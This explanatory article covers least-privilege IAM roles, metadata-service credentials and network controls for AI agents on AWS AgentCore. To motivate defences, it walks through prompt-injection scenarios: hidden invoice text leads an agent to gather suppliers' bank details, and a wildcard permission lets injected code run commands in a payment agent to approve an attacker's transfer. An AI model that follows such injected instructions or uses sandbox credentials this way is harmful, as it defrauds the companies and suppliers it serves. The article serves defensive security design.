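# Least-privilege roles and permissions boundaries for AI agents whose sandboxed code can reach its credentials

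## How an AI agent gets permission to use cloud services

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out storage, computing power and access to AI models. When a program, including an AI agent, requests something from one of these services, such as a stored file, the provider first checks whether it has permission. On AWS, an agent usually acts under a role, an identity with a set of permissions that the customer creates in its own account. Least privilege means granting a role only the permissions its task needs, and a permissions boundary is an extra policy that limits what the role's own policies can grant. Both ideas are older than AI agents, but they matter more with agents because a language model chooses the program's actions while the program is running, and because on several platforms any code in the agent's sandbox can read the role's credentials.

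### Agents and the code they write

An agent is a language model that chooses actions and "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). The model itself only turns text into more text, so it needs an ordinary program to carry out those actions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The agent program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to run a certain command in a certain folder. The agent program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This continues until the model returns an answer with no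 tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Tools differ greatly in how much they let the model do. A weather tool takes a place name and returns a forecast, so its developer knows in advance every kind of request it can produce. The developer of a tool that runs code cannot know this, because the model can write any program. Codex includes such a tool by default, and AWS sells one as a service. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* says the tool is useful because code can do exact calculations and process gigabytes of data, which a model cannot do reliably by reasoning in text. It also warns that agents may run arbitrary code that compromises data, and offers the sandbox as the remedy.

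### The sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that runs an agent or the code it writes. AWS's main product for this is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for building and running agents. One of them, AgentCore Runtime, hosts the agent program. It works with any agent framework and any language model, according to AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*. Another, the Code Interpreter, is a separate sandbox that an agent can call as a tool to run code.

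AgentCore Runtime gives each user session its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and files. By default, AWS shuts the microVM down and wipes its memory after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that AWS has since added an option for agents that need longer, which runs them on managed servers in the customer's account in sessions of up to fourteen days.

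AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that code in a microVM cannot escape it or reach other customers' workloads. This isolation does not cover work done elsewhere on the agent's behalf. Codex has a similar limit. Bolin notes that its sandbox covers its built-in command tool, while tools supplied by other servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

Many tasks also require the sandbox to access outside resources. The ready-made version of the Code Interpreter has the most restrictive settings. To let the code use their own storage, customers create a custom version and assign it an execution role, which is the cloud identity under which a sandbox calls cloud services. AWS says this role defines which AWS resources the interpreter can access. AWS Lambda MicroVMs, a separate product from AgentCore, also run under an execution role. AWS's *Security and permissions*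 describes that role as the source of their access to logs and other services.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, an agent might read suppliers' invoices and write reports on them. One supplier could use white text on a white background in an invoice to tell any software that reads the file to collect the other suppliers' bank details and include them in its report. A person wouldn't see this text, but the agent program extracts all the text in the file and adds it to the prompt, which also contains the developer's instructions. If the model treats the hidden text as another instruction, it may write code to carry it out.

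Developers can tell the model to ignore such requests, and the interface that Codex uses labels messages by origin to show how much weight each should have. Neither measure guarantees that the model will ignore the requests. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that language models are "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms" and that prompt injection can override a developer's instructions. It concludes that the limits on an agent belong outside the model's loop, in controls that give the same result whatever the model has read. AWS sells such controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The reasoning still holds without its products, because the model weighs a rule that exists only in the prompt against all the other text there.

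Even without an attacker, the model may misread its task and write a program that overwrites the wrong files. The program may also load a software library that someone has tampered with. AWS leaves these risks to the customer. For AgentCore Runtime, AWS is responsible for isolating the microVM, and the customer is responsible for the agent's code, its software dependencies, its access controls and preventing prompt injection.

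### Roles and temporary credentials

AWS customers use AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) to decide who may do what in their accounts. An IAM user normally corresponds to one person or application and can have a password or long-lasting access keys. A role has no password or long-lasting keys, and AWS's *IAM roles* describes it as an identity that anyone who needs it can take on, or "assume", provided the account trusts them. Both people and AWS services that run code for a customer can assume roles.

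A role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and a permissions policy, which is an identity-based policy that lists what the role may do once someone has assumed it. For an agent on AgentCore Runtime, the trust policy names the AgentCore service. The sample in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* also requires that the request come from the customer's own account and concern an AgentCore resource in a given region. Without such conditions, an outsider might get the service to use the role on the wrong party's behalf, a weakness called the confused deputy problem. AWS recommends also naming the exact agent if the customer knows it.

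When AgentCore assumes the role, AWS opens a role session and issues temporary credentials for it. These are strings of characters that a program uses to sign its requests, so that AWS can identify the role session each request comes from. The credentials expire with the session. A caller that assumes a role directly can request a session of up to twelve hours if the role's settings permit it, but the maximum is one hour if the caller used one role to assume another.

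A role session is the period during which one set of credentials is valid. It is separate from an AgentCore session, which is a period of work with a particular user in a microVM that AWS provides. Each has its own time limit. The trust policy controls only who may open a role session. Programs inside the microVM get the credentials from a metadata service, and the trust policy does not control which programs request them.

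### What a policy contains

AWS stores most policies as structured text made up of statements. The statement below would let the invoice agent read incoming invoices from Amazon S3, the AWS storage service. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. A prefix is the start of a file's name and works much like a folder.

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/incoming/*",
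  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "s3:ResourceAccount": "${aws:PrincipalAccount}"
    }
  }
}
```

- **Effect** is either Allow or Deny.
- **Action** names the operation, in this case fetching a file.
- **Resource** gives the full AWS name of whatever the action applies to. The asterisk stands for any further characters, so this statement covers every file under the "incoming" prefix and no others.
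- **Condition** is optional and adds a test that the request must pass. This one requires the bucket to belong to the same account as the role, so the permission would not extend to a bucket of that name in someone else's account. AWS's *Using Terminal Commands with an execution role* uses the same condition in its example of a code sandbox with access to storage.

The statement does not name the role because an identity-based policy applies to whichever identity the administrator attaches it to. A resource-based policy is attached to the resource instead, in this case the bucket, so it has to name the users, roles or accounts it applies to. A trust policy is a resource-based policy attached to a role.

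AWS denies requests by default. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes two kinds of denial. An implicit deny occurs when no applicable policy allows the request. An explicit deny occurs when an applicable policy contains a Deny statement that matches the request, and it overrides any Allow statements.

The difference matters when someone later changes the policies. Suppose the invoice agent's role has no statement about deleting files, so a request to delete an invoice fails by implicit deny. An administrator then attaches a second policy that allows every S3 action, to fix an unrelated problem. The same request now succeeds, because AWS combines the Allow statements from all the policies on a role. If the original policy had explicitly denied deletion, the request would still fail.

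A policy attached to the resource can also grant permissions. According to AWS, for most resources in the same account, an Allow in either the identity-based policy or the resource-based policy is enough. An administrator who reads only the role's own policies may therefore miss part of what the role can do. When the role and the resource belong to different accounts, both policies must allow the request. AWS has nine types of policy, and several, including permissions boundaries, only restrict permissions.

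### The invoice agent

The invoice agent belongs to a company that keeps its suppliers' invoices in one S3 bucket. Every night the company's accounting application starts the agent and gives it the names of the new files. The agent reads the files from the "incoming" prefix, checks the totals, and writes its reports under a "reports" prefix in the same bucket. The model writes new code to check the totals each time because suppliers lay out their invoices differently.

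The agent program runs on AgentCore Runtime and runs model-written code in the same microVM. The model runs separately in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for calling language models.

| Component | Where it runs | Role it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting application | The company's own servers on AWS | A separate role that may start the agent |
| Agent program | The microVM | The invoice agent's execution role |
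| Code written by the model | The same microVM | The invoice agent's execution role |
| Language model | Amazon Bedrock, outside the microVM | None: it receives text and returns text |

The execution role's identity-based policy allows four things:

- reading files under "incoming";
- writing files under "reports";
- calling one named model;
- writing to the agent's own logs.

The accounting application supplies the file names, so the role does not need permission to list the bucket's contents. AWS's sample policy for AgentCore Runtime is broader than this role because it lets the agent call every foundation model in Bedrock and includes tracing and performance-metric permissions that the invoice agent does not need.

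The company chose a design in which the agent program and the code written by the model share one role. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises customers to limit such a role to what they intend it to do, because language models can generate arbitrary code. The company could instead have kept the agent program in AgentCore Runtime and sent the model's code to a custom Code Interpreter with its own execution role, but that design is more complex.

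Suppose the code in the microVM does something it should not, because an invoice contained a hidden instruction or the model made a mistake. The microVM keeps the code away from other sessions and other customers. But the company's invoices, reports and logs are outside the microVM, as is everything else in its cloud account, and the code can send requests to the services that hold them. What limits the damage the code can do in that account?

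## How credentials reach code inside the sandbox

The code can send those requests because AgentCore supplies the credentials of the agent's execution role to any program in the microVM that requests them.

### From the role to a signed request

The credentials reach a program in four steps:

1. AgentCore assumes the execution role, and AWS issues temporary credentials for the role session.
2. AgentCore makes the credentials available through the metadata service, an address inside the microVM that hands them to programs running there.
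3. A program requests the credentials from that address and uses them to sign a request to an AWS service such as S3.
4. AgentCore supplies new credentials before the old ones expire, and programs collect them in the same way.

Developers rarely write code to find credentials or sign requests, because most programs call AWS through one of its software development kits (SDKs), libraries that do both automatically. According to AWS's *IMDS credential provider*, the SDKs search several places for credentials by default, including the metadata service of Amazon EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service. AWS describes AgentCore's metadata service as similar to the one on EC2.

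When the invoice agent's program requests a file under "incoming" through the SDK, the SDK gets the credentials, signs the request and sends it to S3. The SDK does the same for code written by the model, so a program the model writes to read an invoice from S3 acts under the execution role even if nothing in it refers to credentials.

This arrangement is safer than the older practice of storing long-lasting access keys in a program's files, because developers sometimes accidentally publish those keys with the code. But the metadata service doesn't distinguish the agent program from anything else running in the microVM.

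AgentCore's metadata service takes its name from Firecracker, the open-source software that AWS uses to run microVMs. Firecracker's *microVM Metadata Service* describes the service as a data store through which the host (the physical server) shares information with the system inside a microVM. Programs in a microVM cannot reach it unless the host's operator connects it to one of the microVM's network interfaces. On AgentCore, AWS operates the host and uses the service to deliver credentials whenever a customer configures an execution role.

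### What AWS warns about

AWS warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials". The warning covers AgentCore Runtime, Code Interpreter and Browser, which gives an agent a web browser to control.

In the invoice agent's microVM, "any code" includes:

- the agent program that the company's developers wrote;
- every program that the model writes to check totals;
- every software library that either of them loads, including one that someone has tampered with.

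People can also reach an agent's credentials through its sandbox. AgentCore Runtime lets callers run commands in a session's microVM, and since June 2026 it has also offered them an interactive terminal there. AWS notes that these commands have full access to any credentials in the microVM, so anyone allowed to open a terminal in an agent's session can also access the role's credentials. AWS advises customers to let fewer people open a terminal than use the agent.

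The credentials are available in every network mode. Customers can give a Code Interpreter access to the public internet, connect it to their own private network, or limit its outside connections with a mode called "sandbox". These settings control the microVM's traffic with other networks, so they don't block requests to the metadata service, which go only from the microVM to its host.

Network restrictions can still make it harder to send data or copied credentials elsewhere, although they have had gaps. Mariusz Gebala, who develops a tool for auditing cloud accounts, reports that in April 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks published research showing that code in the Code Interpreter could send data out through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. AWS had tightened the "sandbox" mode by the time the research was published.

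Credentials can also leave the microVM without any code in it reading them. AWS offers a ready-made agent program called the harness. AWS's *Security and access controls* warns that callers who can change certain model settings can redirect the harness's signed requests, along with session credentials, to an address they choose. The harness passes these settings on without checking them. AWS suggests that customers remove the settings from requests by people they don't fully trust, or accept only approved values.

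Running the agent under a less powerful user account doesn't remove the exposure. AWS recommends that customers who build their own container images not run them as root, the Linux account with full control of a system. Avoiding root limits the damage from some software flaws, but AWS's warning about the metadata service makes no exception for programs that run under other accounts.

### Session isolation and credential isolation

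Each session of the invoice agent runs in its own microVM, so code in one session cannot read the memory of another. But a session's credentials are available inside the same microVM as the code that might misuse them. The hidden instruction in an invoice takes effect in the session that reads it, and code that the model writes there can request the credentials like any other program.

Sessions in separate microVMs can still share the same permissions. Both sessions of the invoice agent use the same execution role. Code in the first session cannot read an invoice from the second session's memory, but it can fetch the same invoice from S3, because the role allows access to everything under "incoming". According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS added a way in October 2026 for a single role policy to limit each session to its own data. It works only for agents on the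 newer version of the Runtime platform, and the customer has to write the policy.

The customer also has to control which users can enter each session. AgentCore doesn't check that a session belongs to the user an application is acting for. AWS leaves it to the application to record which sessions belong to which users. This matters little for the invoice agent, because only the accounting application starts it. But a customer service agent could have thousands of users, and if its application accepted session identifiers from them without checking, one user could enter another's session even if the microVMs were working correctly.

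### Which AgentCore products need a role

According to AWS's technical reference, customers must supply a role to create an agent on AgentCore Runtime (*CreateAgentRuntime*), but the role is optional when they create a code interpreter (*CreateCodeInterpreter*) or a browser (*CreateBrowser*).

| Product | What runs in the microVM | Execution role | Example of what the role is for |
|---|---|---|---|
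| Runtime | The agent program and any code it starts | Required | Calling a model in Bedrock |
| Code Interpreter | Code that an agent sends to it | Optional | Reading and writing files in S3 |
| Browser | A web browser that an agent controls | Optional | Saving recordings of sessions to S3 |

Pulumi, which makes software for setting up cloud resources, describes the role as required when the Code Interpreter uses the "sandbox" network mode, but AWS's own reference doesn't include this requirement. AWS's reference is the more direct source, but a customer who plans to leave out the role should test the exact configuration first.

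AgentCore delivers role credentials only when a Code Interpreter has an execution role, so an interpreter without one should have no role credentials for code to read. The invoice company could run the model's calculations in such an interpreter, but the agent program would then have to pass it the invoice data.

If a developer sets up the harness with AWS's command-line tool and doesn't name a role, the tool creates one and adds permissions for the features in use. AWS warns against using the policies it generates in production because they grant broad access. This role's credentials reach the microVM the same way as any other role's.

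### Agents that share an instance

In August 2026, AWS added Instances to AgentCore Runtime as an option for longer sessions on managed EC2 virtual machines. Customers can also use it for agents that need GPUs. Each session has its own virtual machine, but several agents can work together in one session and share its files.

Agents on an instance run either in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, or directly as ordinary processes. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that neither arrangement is a security boundary between agents on the same instance. Each agent has its own execution role, and AgentCore refreshes the credentials periodically, but any code on the instance can read every agent's credentials.

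In the original documentation, from August 2026, AWS wrote that code on an instance could read "the credentials available to it". A customer could have taken this to mean that each agent saw only its own credentials, a reading that the current wording rules out.

Suppose the company adds a payment agent, whose role can approve transfers to suppliers, and runs it on the same instance as the invoice agent. The invoice agent's role still can't approve anything, but a hidden instruction in an invoice could lead its model to write code that uses the payment agent's credentials. An administrator who checked each role separately would miss this risk. AWS advises customers to run agents that need different permissions in separate sessions, which would give these two agents separate instances.

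Two other roles in this setup are easy to confuse with the execution role. AgentCore uses an infrastructure role to start and manage the instances, and each instance has a role for collecting system logs. The agent gets its permissions from neither. AWS recommends limiting the infrastructure role too, because it can manage computing resources in the customer's account.

Since November 2026, customers have been able to run an agent on Instances with elevated privileges, which on Linux means as root. Such an agent can read every file and credential on its instance. It can also stop the AgentCore components that collect logs, so the logs of its actions may be incomplete. AgentCore therefore runs each privileged agent on its own instance, which AgentCore can still shut down from outside. Anyone with permission to create or update agents can turn this mode on, so the customer has to decide who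 gets that permission.

In November 2026, AWS also added an option for agents on Instances to run their own virtual machines, for example to sandbox the code they write. This could restore a boundary between the agent program and the model's code, but it would protect the credentials only if the customer prevented those virtual machines from reaching them.

### Forged requests and version 2

The metadata service was a known target long before AI agents. On EC2, its original version returned a role's credentials in response to one simple web request. Only programs on the machine could send that request, but an outsider could sometimes trick one into sending it. Many web applications fetch an address on a user's behalf, for example to show a preview of a link. If the application doesn't check the address, a user can enter the metadata service's address and may receive the reply. Security researchers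 call this server-side request forgery.

The best-known case is the breach at Capital One, a US bank. In July 2019 the bank announced that an intruder had taken personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, mostly from credit card applications. The intruder, a former AWS engineer, exploited a misconfigured firewall in front of a web application on AWS. By the usual account, she got the firewall to forward a request to the metadata service, which returned the temporary credentials of the firewall's role. Because that role could list and read files in the bank's S3 storage, she was able to copy them.

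AWS introduced version 2 of the EC2 metadata service in November 2019, less than four months after the bank's announcement. AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works* explains that a program must first obtain a token, which is a temporary string of characters, by sending a different type of request from the one it uses for metadata. It must then include the token in every metadata request. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, a token can be valid for between one second and six hours. The token itself doesn't give access to any AWS service.

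Version 2 stops many forged requests because an outsider usually controls only the address that an application visits. The outsider can't make the application send the different type of request that produces a token, or add that token to the next request. An application that lets outsiders control the whole request could still be vulnerable.

Version 2 protects a machine only if its metadata service refuses version 1 requests. The SDKs try version 2 first and fall back to version 1 after certain errors, but an attacker can use any version the service accepts. Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's operating system for EC2, requires version 2 by default. AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* describes an equivalent setting for AgentCore Runtime. Gebala reports that AWS made version 2 the default on AgentCore from 14 February 2026. Customers with older agents should still check the setting, and the security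 company Trend Micro includes this check in its guidance on reviewing AWS accounts.

How much version 2 helps depends on the agent's tools. If an agent can fetch web pages but cannot run code, a prompt injection might cause its model to request the address of the metadata service. Version 2 should block that request if the tool can only fetch a given address, because the tool cannot obtain a token first. If the agent can run code, its model can write a program that obtains the token and then makes the request, as the SDK does for legitimate programs.

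The Capital One intruder was outside the machine and needed a firewall flaw to reach its metadata service. Code in an agent's sandbox can request credentials from the metadata service directly, because the service exists to supply them to programs on the machine. Requiring version 2 is still worthwhile because the agent program may also have flaws, but AWS's warning about code in the microVM applies either way.

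EC2 customers can also turn the metadata service off entirely. No code on the instance can then read its metadata, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, so programs that rely on the role must get credentials some other way. AWS's documented metadata settings for AgentCore Runtime only control whether the service requires version 2.

### Other platforms

Other cloud platforms also give running code an identity, and they deliver its credentials in different ways. Google Cloud calls this identity a service account, and Microsoft Azure calls it a managed identity.

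| Platform | Where code finds the credentials | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | Metadata service in the microVM | Temporary credentials for the execution role |
| AWS Lambda, which runs short functions | Environment variables, which are settings that a program can read directly | Temporary credentials for the function's execution role |
| Amazon ECS, which runs containers | A local address for the container's credentials | Temporary credentials for the role assigned to the container's task |
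| Google Compute Engine virtual machines | Metadata server | Access tokens for the attached service account |
| Azure virtual machines | Metadata service | Access tokens for the managed identity |

Lambda functions receive their role's credentials through environment variables, without a metadata service, so version 2 of that service makes no difference to them. Any code that a function runs can normally read these variables. An agent that ran model-written code inside a Lambda function would therefore expose the function's role in much the same way as on AgentCore.

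Besides the credentials for its own role, a container may be able to get those for the role of the EC2 machine it runs on, through the machine's metadata service. The default settings of Amazon Linux 2023 allow this because some containers depend on that service. Customers who run agents in containers on their own machines therefore have to consider both roles.

Google Cloud and Azure both require requests to their metadata services to include a specific header, a labelled line of text sent with a web request. This blocks many forged requests for the same reason that version 2 does on AWS, but code already running on the machine can add the header. On AWS, a program signs each request with its credentials and doesn't send the secret part. On Google Cloud and Azure, it sends the access token itself, so anyone who obtains the token can normally use it until it expires.

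## Why the role's permissions become the effective limit

In the company's cloud account, the limit on that damage is the execution role's permissions. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The company can't presume that the code will stay on task.
2. The code can read the role's credentials.
3. AWS judges a request by who signed it and the circumstances in which it arrived, not by the purpose of the program that signed it.
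4. When code calls an AWS service directly, AWS doesn't consult the agent's prompt, its list of tools or the guardrails on its model.

If all four premises hold, the role's effective permissions (the requests AWS allows after evaluating every applicable policy) determine what the code can do to cloud resources. The agent's instructions only influence what the code is likely to do. Each premise has exceptions, and some of them change this conclusion.

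### Whether the code stays on task

AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use any permission they grant it. Developers of an ordinary program can read its source code, list the requests it makes and grant permissions for those. An agent's source code shows which tools it has, but not which ones it will use or on what data. If one of the tools runs code, even the list of tools shows little about which requests the agent might make.

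AWS describes several ways an agent could go wrong. An agent cleaning up temporary files might mistake production data for them, and one analyzing storage costs might wrongly conclude that some data is unused and delete it. Neither mistake requires an attacker. A prompt injection might lead an agent meant only to query a database to change its records, and a tool that someone has tampered with might copy data out using the agent's permissions. Agents can also make thousands of requests in seconds, so a person may notice a mistake too late to stop it.

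Training a model to resist prompt injection, labelling untrusted text and screening for attacks all reduce the risk, but David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, he compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its prompt. David C therefore recommends planning for the worst case, an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice agent, this would mean a supplier whose own programs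 run under the execution role.

A company can weaken the first premise by letting the agent run only programs that its developers have reviewed. A hidden instruction could still make the agent choose the wrong program, but it couldn't add a new one. The invoice company, however, would lose the flexibility to handle each supplier's layout.

### Whether the code can use the role

The second premise holds for any AgentCore microVM with an execution role, because the metadata service gives the role's credentials to any program running in it. It doesn't hold for a Code Interpreter without a role, or for designs in which a service outside the sandbox keeps the credentials.

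The role's permissions could still be the effective limit even if the code couldn't read the credentials. Suppose only the agent program could get them, and it fetched files from S3 whenever the model's code asked. The code could still ask for any file the role can read, and the agent program would sign the request. This design would narrow the code's access only if the agent program checked that each file was part of the current task. The argument therefore requires only that the code can cause requests under the role, and reading the credentials is the most direct way to do that. Readable credentials add a further risk, because someone can copy them and use them elsewhere.

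### What AWS considers when it judges a request

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes three steps. AWS authenticates the sender, assembles information about the request, and compares this information with the applicable policies. According to AWS's *Processing the request context*, the information covers:

- the user or role that sent the request;
- the action it wants to perform;
- the resource concerned;
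- data about that resource, such as its tags;
- data about the circumstances, such as the sender's IP address and the time of day.

None of this shows AWS why the program sent the request. While checking one supplier's invoice, the invoice agent's code might fetch an invoice from another supplier. It might be looking for a duplicate charge, or following a hidden instruction to collect bank details. The request is the same in both cases, so AWS allows both or denies both.

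Some of the information in a request can indicate how it arose. Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). AWS runs several MCP servers and labels the requests that come through them. A policy can check for these labels and, for example, let a developer delete files but refuse an agent that tries to do so through one of these servers with the same role. AWS says that callers can't forge the labels. Customers who run their own MCP servers have to program the server to add labels when it assumes a role, so they have to trust that nobody has altered its code.

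The labels apply only to requests that pass through an MCP server. If an agent runs code that calls S3 directly, its request has no label and a rule against labelled deletions doesn't stop it. AWS acknowledges this gap. A customer can close it by allowing an action only when the label is present, as one of AWS's sample policies does. A direct call then fails by implicit deny, but code with the role's credentials could still try to send its request through the MCP server.

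### Controls that a direct call avoids

The invoice agent's prompt might tell it to open only tonight's invoices, and it might have a tool that accepts only those file names. Neither limits a program that sends its own requests to S3, because S3 receives a signed request and has no access to the prompt or tool list.

Guardrails on the model have a similar gap. AWS sells guardrails that use small AI models to screen a language model's inputs and outputs. They might detect a hidden instruction in an invoice or block a suspicious program before the agent runs it. Once the program is running, however, its requests go straight to S3, so the guardrails can screen only the output that the agent program passes back to the model.

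A tool list can be a firm limit if none of the tools runs code or commands. AWS suggests removing such tools from agents that can do all their work through MCP servers. The invoice agent can't work only through MCP servers because it checks totals by running code.

AgentCore Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, is a stronger control because it enforces its rules outside the microVM. It can check values in a tool call, such as the amount of a payment. But code can skip the gateway if the invoice agent's role can also read the bucket directly. Limiting the role to calling the gateway forces every request for an invoice to meet the gateway's rules.

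Customers can also put a gateway in front of an agent to check who is calling it. AWS warns that this works only if callers can't reach the agent by another route, and tells customers to make the agent accept calls only from the gateway.

### Controls that apply outside the sandbox

Code in the microVM can't switch off controls that AWS enforces on the network or when evaluating requests. Some of these controls limit the code itself, while others mainly limit someone who has copied the credentials.

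| Control | Effect on code in the microVM | Effect on copied credentials used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The role's policies and permissions boundary, and any organization-wide caps | Limit every request under the role | The same |
| Network restrictions on the microVM | Limit which services the code can contact | None |
| Policy on a network endpoint | Limits requests through that endpoint | None, unless requests use that endpoint |
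| Condition on the source network | None, if the code is on the expected network | Blocks requests from other networks |
| Credential expiry | Little, because AgentCore supplies new credentials | Ends access when the credentials expire |
| Session revocation | Blocks credentials issued before a chosen time | The same |
| Detection | Can alert someone after a request | The same |

#### Network restrictions and endpoint policies

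According to AWS, the Code Interpreter's "sandbox" network mode still lets code contact S3. If all of an agent's sensitive data is in S3, this mode would leave the most important connection open.

Customers have more control if they connect an agent to their own virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within AWS. They can set rules for the agent's traffic and add VPC endpoints, which are private connections to particular AWS services. AWS notes that a VPC without internet access needs these endpoints. If the VPC has no route to a service, code can't contact that service even if the role has permission to use it.

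A customer can also attach a policy to an endpoint. AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies* explains that this policy controls who can use the endpoint to access a service but doesn't replace the policies on the role or the resource. The default policy allows everything, and some services don't support endpoint policies.

The invoice company could write an endpoint policy that allows access only to its own bucket and to the AWS bucket that holds the agent's container image. Provided the VPC had no other route to S3, this would block uploads that the role's policies can't. For example, a hidden instruction might supply credentials for an attacker's own AWS account, and sandboxed code could use them to upload invoices to the attacker's bucket. AWS would check that upload against the attacker's permissions, not the execution role's.

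#### Conditions on the source network

A policy can also check where a request came from. AWS suggests listing the company's IP addresses, VPCs and endpoints as the expected networks. The check depends on the route because AWS, according to its list of global condition keys, records the VPC for requests sent through a VPC endpoint and the sender's public IP address for all others. The policy also needs an exception for requests that one AWS service makes to another on the role's behalf, or it may block ordinary work such as reading encrypted files.

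If the invoice agent's role worked only from the company's VPC, someone who copied its credentials to a computer outside it couldn't use them there, but code in the microVM could still use them because its requests would come from the VPC.

EC2 customers can check more precisely where credentials are used. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* describes two condition keys that hold the VPC and private IP address of the machine that received the credentials. A policy can compare these with the origin of each request, so that credentials issued to one machine don't work on another. The comparison requires VPC endpoints, and AWS's example policy denies requests that don't go through one.

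Lambda and a few other services have condition keys that identify where AWS delivered a role's credentials, such as a particular function. AWS lists no such key for AgentCore. Customers can restrict an AgentCore role to their own VPC, but this doesn't tie its credentials to a single microVM.

#### Expiry and revocation

A role session lasts one hour by default, according to AWS. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives lifetimes of 15 minutes to 36 hours across all types of temporary credentials. Even 15 minutes is a long time for a program that can send thousands of requests in seconds. Expiry helps more against someone who wants to keep using copied credentials for days.

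Revocation can end access sooner, but it doesn't cancel the credentials. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that credentials remain valid until they expire, but that AWS evaluates their permissions on every request. An administrator can therefore block them by changing the role's policy. The usual method is an explicit deny for all credentials AWS issued before a chosen time.

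AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that revoking a role's sessions blocks everyone with a current session of that role. If one session of an invoice agent went wrong, revocation would interrupt all the others. Administrators can also write a policy that denies a particular session, if they can identify it.

The explicit deny doesn't cover credentials issued after the chosen time. If AgentCore supplied new ones to the same microVM, the code there could continue with them. The company would also have to shut down the session, and remove the invoice that caused the problem before starting another session.

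#### Detecting use outside the runtime

AWS CloudTrail, which logs requests to AWS services, records requests made with copied credentials under the role's own name. To help detect these requests, the security software company Elastic published the rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* in July 2026. The rule raises an alert when an AgentCore role successfully calls a service that it hasn't called in the past seven days, excluding services that agents normally use, such as Bedrock and logging.

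Despite its title, the rule doesn't test where a request came from. Elastic leaves the investigator to check the address afterwards. The rule can therefore flag a legitimate new feature and miss theft through a familiar service. For example, the invoice agent reads from S3 every night, so someone who used its credentials to copy invoices from S3 wouldn't trigger the rule. Customers also have to adjust the rule if their role names don't match the patterns it looks for.

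The rule counts only successful requests, which makes it less useful for a role with few permissions. If someone tried the invoice agent's credentials on a database service, AWS would refuse the request and the rule would raise no alert. David C recommends monitoring failed calls too, because attackers probably need several attempts. Refused requests should be rare for an agent with four permissions, so they are worth investigating.

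### What the role can reach indirectly

Code in the sandbox can use the network connections available to it to take any action on cloud resources that the role's effective permissions allow. A list of those permissions can understate the danger, because some of them let code act through another identity.

If the execution role has permission to assume a second role, and the second role's trust policy also allows this, code in the sandbox can open a session with the second role's permissions. AWS recommends this arrangement as a way to reduce permissions. The agent program assumes the second role for one tool and adds a session policy that limits the session to what the tool needs. But the caller decides whether to add a session policy, so other code in the same microVM could assume the second role without one and get all its permissions.

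Sandboxed code may also gain access by passing a role to a service. Whoever creates a Lambda function or an AgentCore agent chooses its execution role and needs IAM permission to pass that role to the service. If the code can create a function and pass it a powerful role, the function can do things that the sandbox's own role can't.

An agent may also be able to invoke a more privileged agent. The company now runs its payment agent in a separate session, as AWS advises, so the invoice agent can't read its credentials on a shared instance. The invoice agent needs to tell the payment agent when a report is ready. The permission it needs for this is `InvokeAgentRuntime`. Several other AgentCore actions have names that begin the same way, including two for running commands in an agent's microVM. To save time, an administrator grants `InvokeAgentRuntime*`. The asterisk adds both of the command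 actions, which makes the following possible:

1. A hidden instruction leads the invoice agent's model to write code that runs a program in the payment agent's microVM. The invoice agent's role allows this.
2. The program uses the payment agent's role to approve a transfer to the attacker. The payment agent's role allows this.

An administrator who searched the invoice agent's policy for payment permissions would find none. Granting only `InvokeAgentRuntime` would prevent the first step. The company could also attach a resource-based policy to the payment agent that explicitly denies commands from the invoice agent's role. To find such problems, a reviewer has to check what each role can assume, pass or invoke, then repeat the check for the roles it can reach that way.

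### The role and the people who invoke it

AWS advises customers to give an execution role no more privileges than the users who can invoke it. Otherwise a user can get the agent to do things that the user lacks permission to do directly. For example, if a clerk can see only her own department's invoices but the agent she uses can read every department's, she might be able to see the others just by asking for them.

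The payment agent breaks this rule, since its role can approve transfers and the invoice agent's role can't. Fixing the asterisk doesn't solve this, because the invoice agent could still invoke the payment agent normally and send it a false report. To keep this design, the company needs a check on transfers that neither agent can change.

The rule is harder to apply when the invoker is a program. The accounting application can start the invoice agent, but it might not have permission to read the invoices itself. Giving it that permission would technically satisfy the rule but make the account less secure. A better test is whether anyone who controls the application could use the agent to get data or take actions the company wouldn't otherwise allow them.

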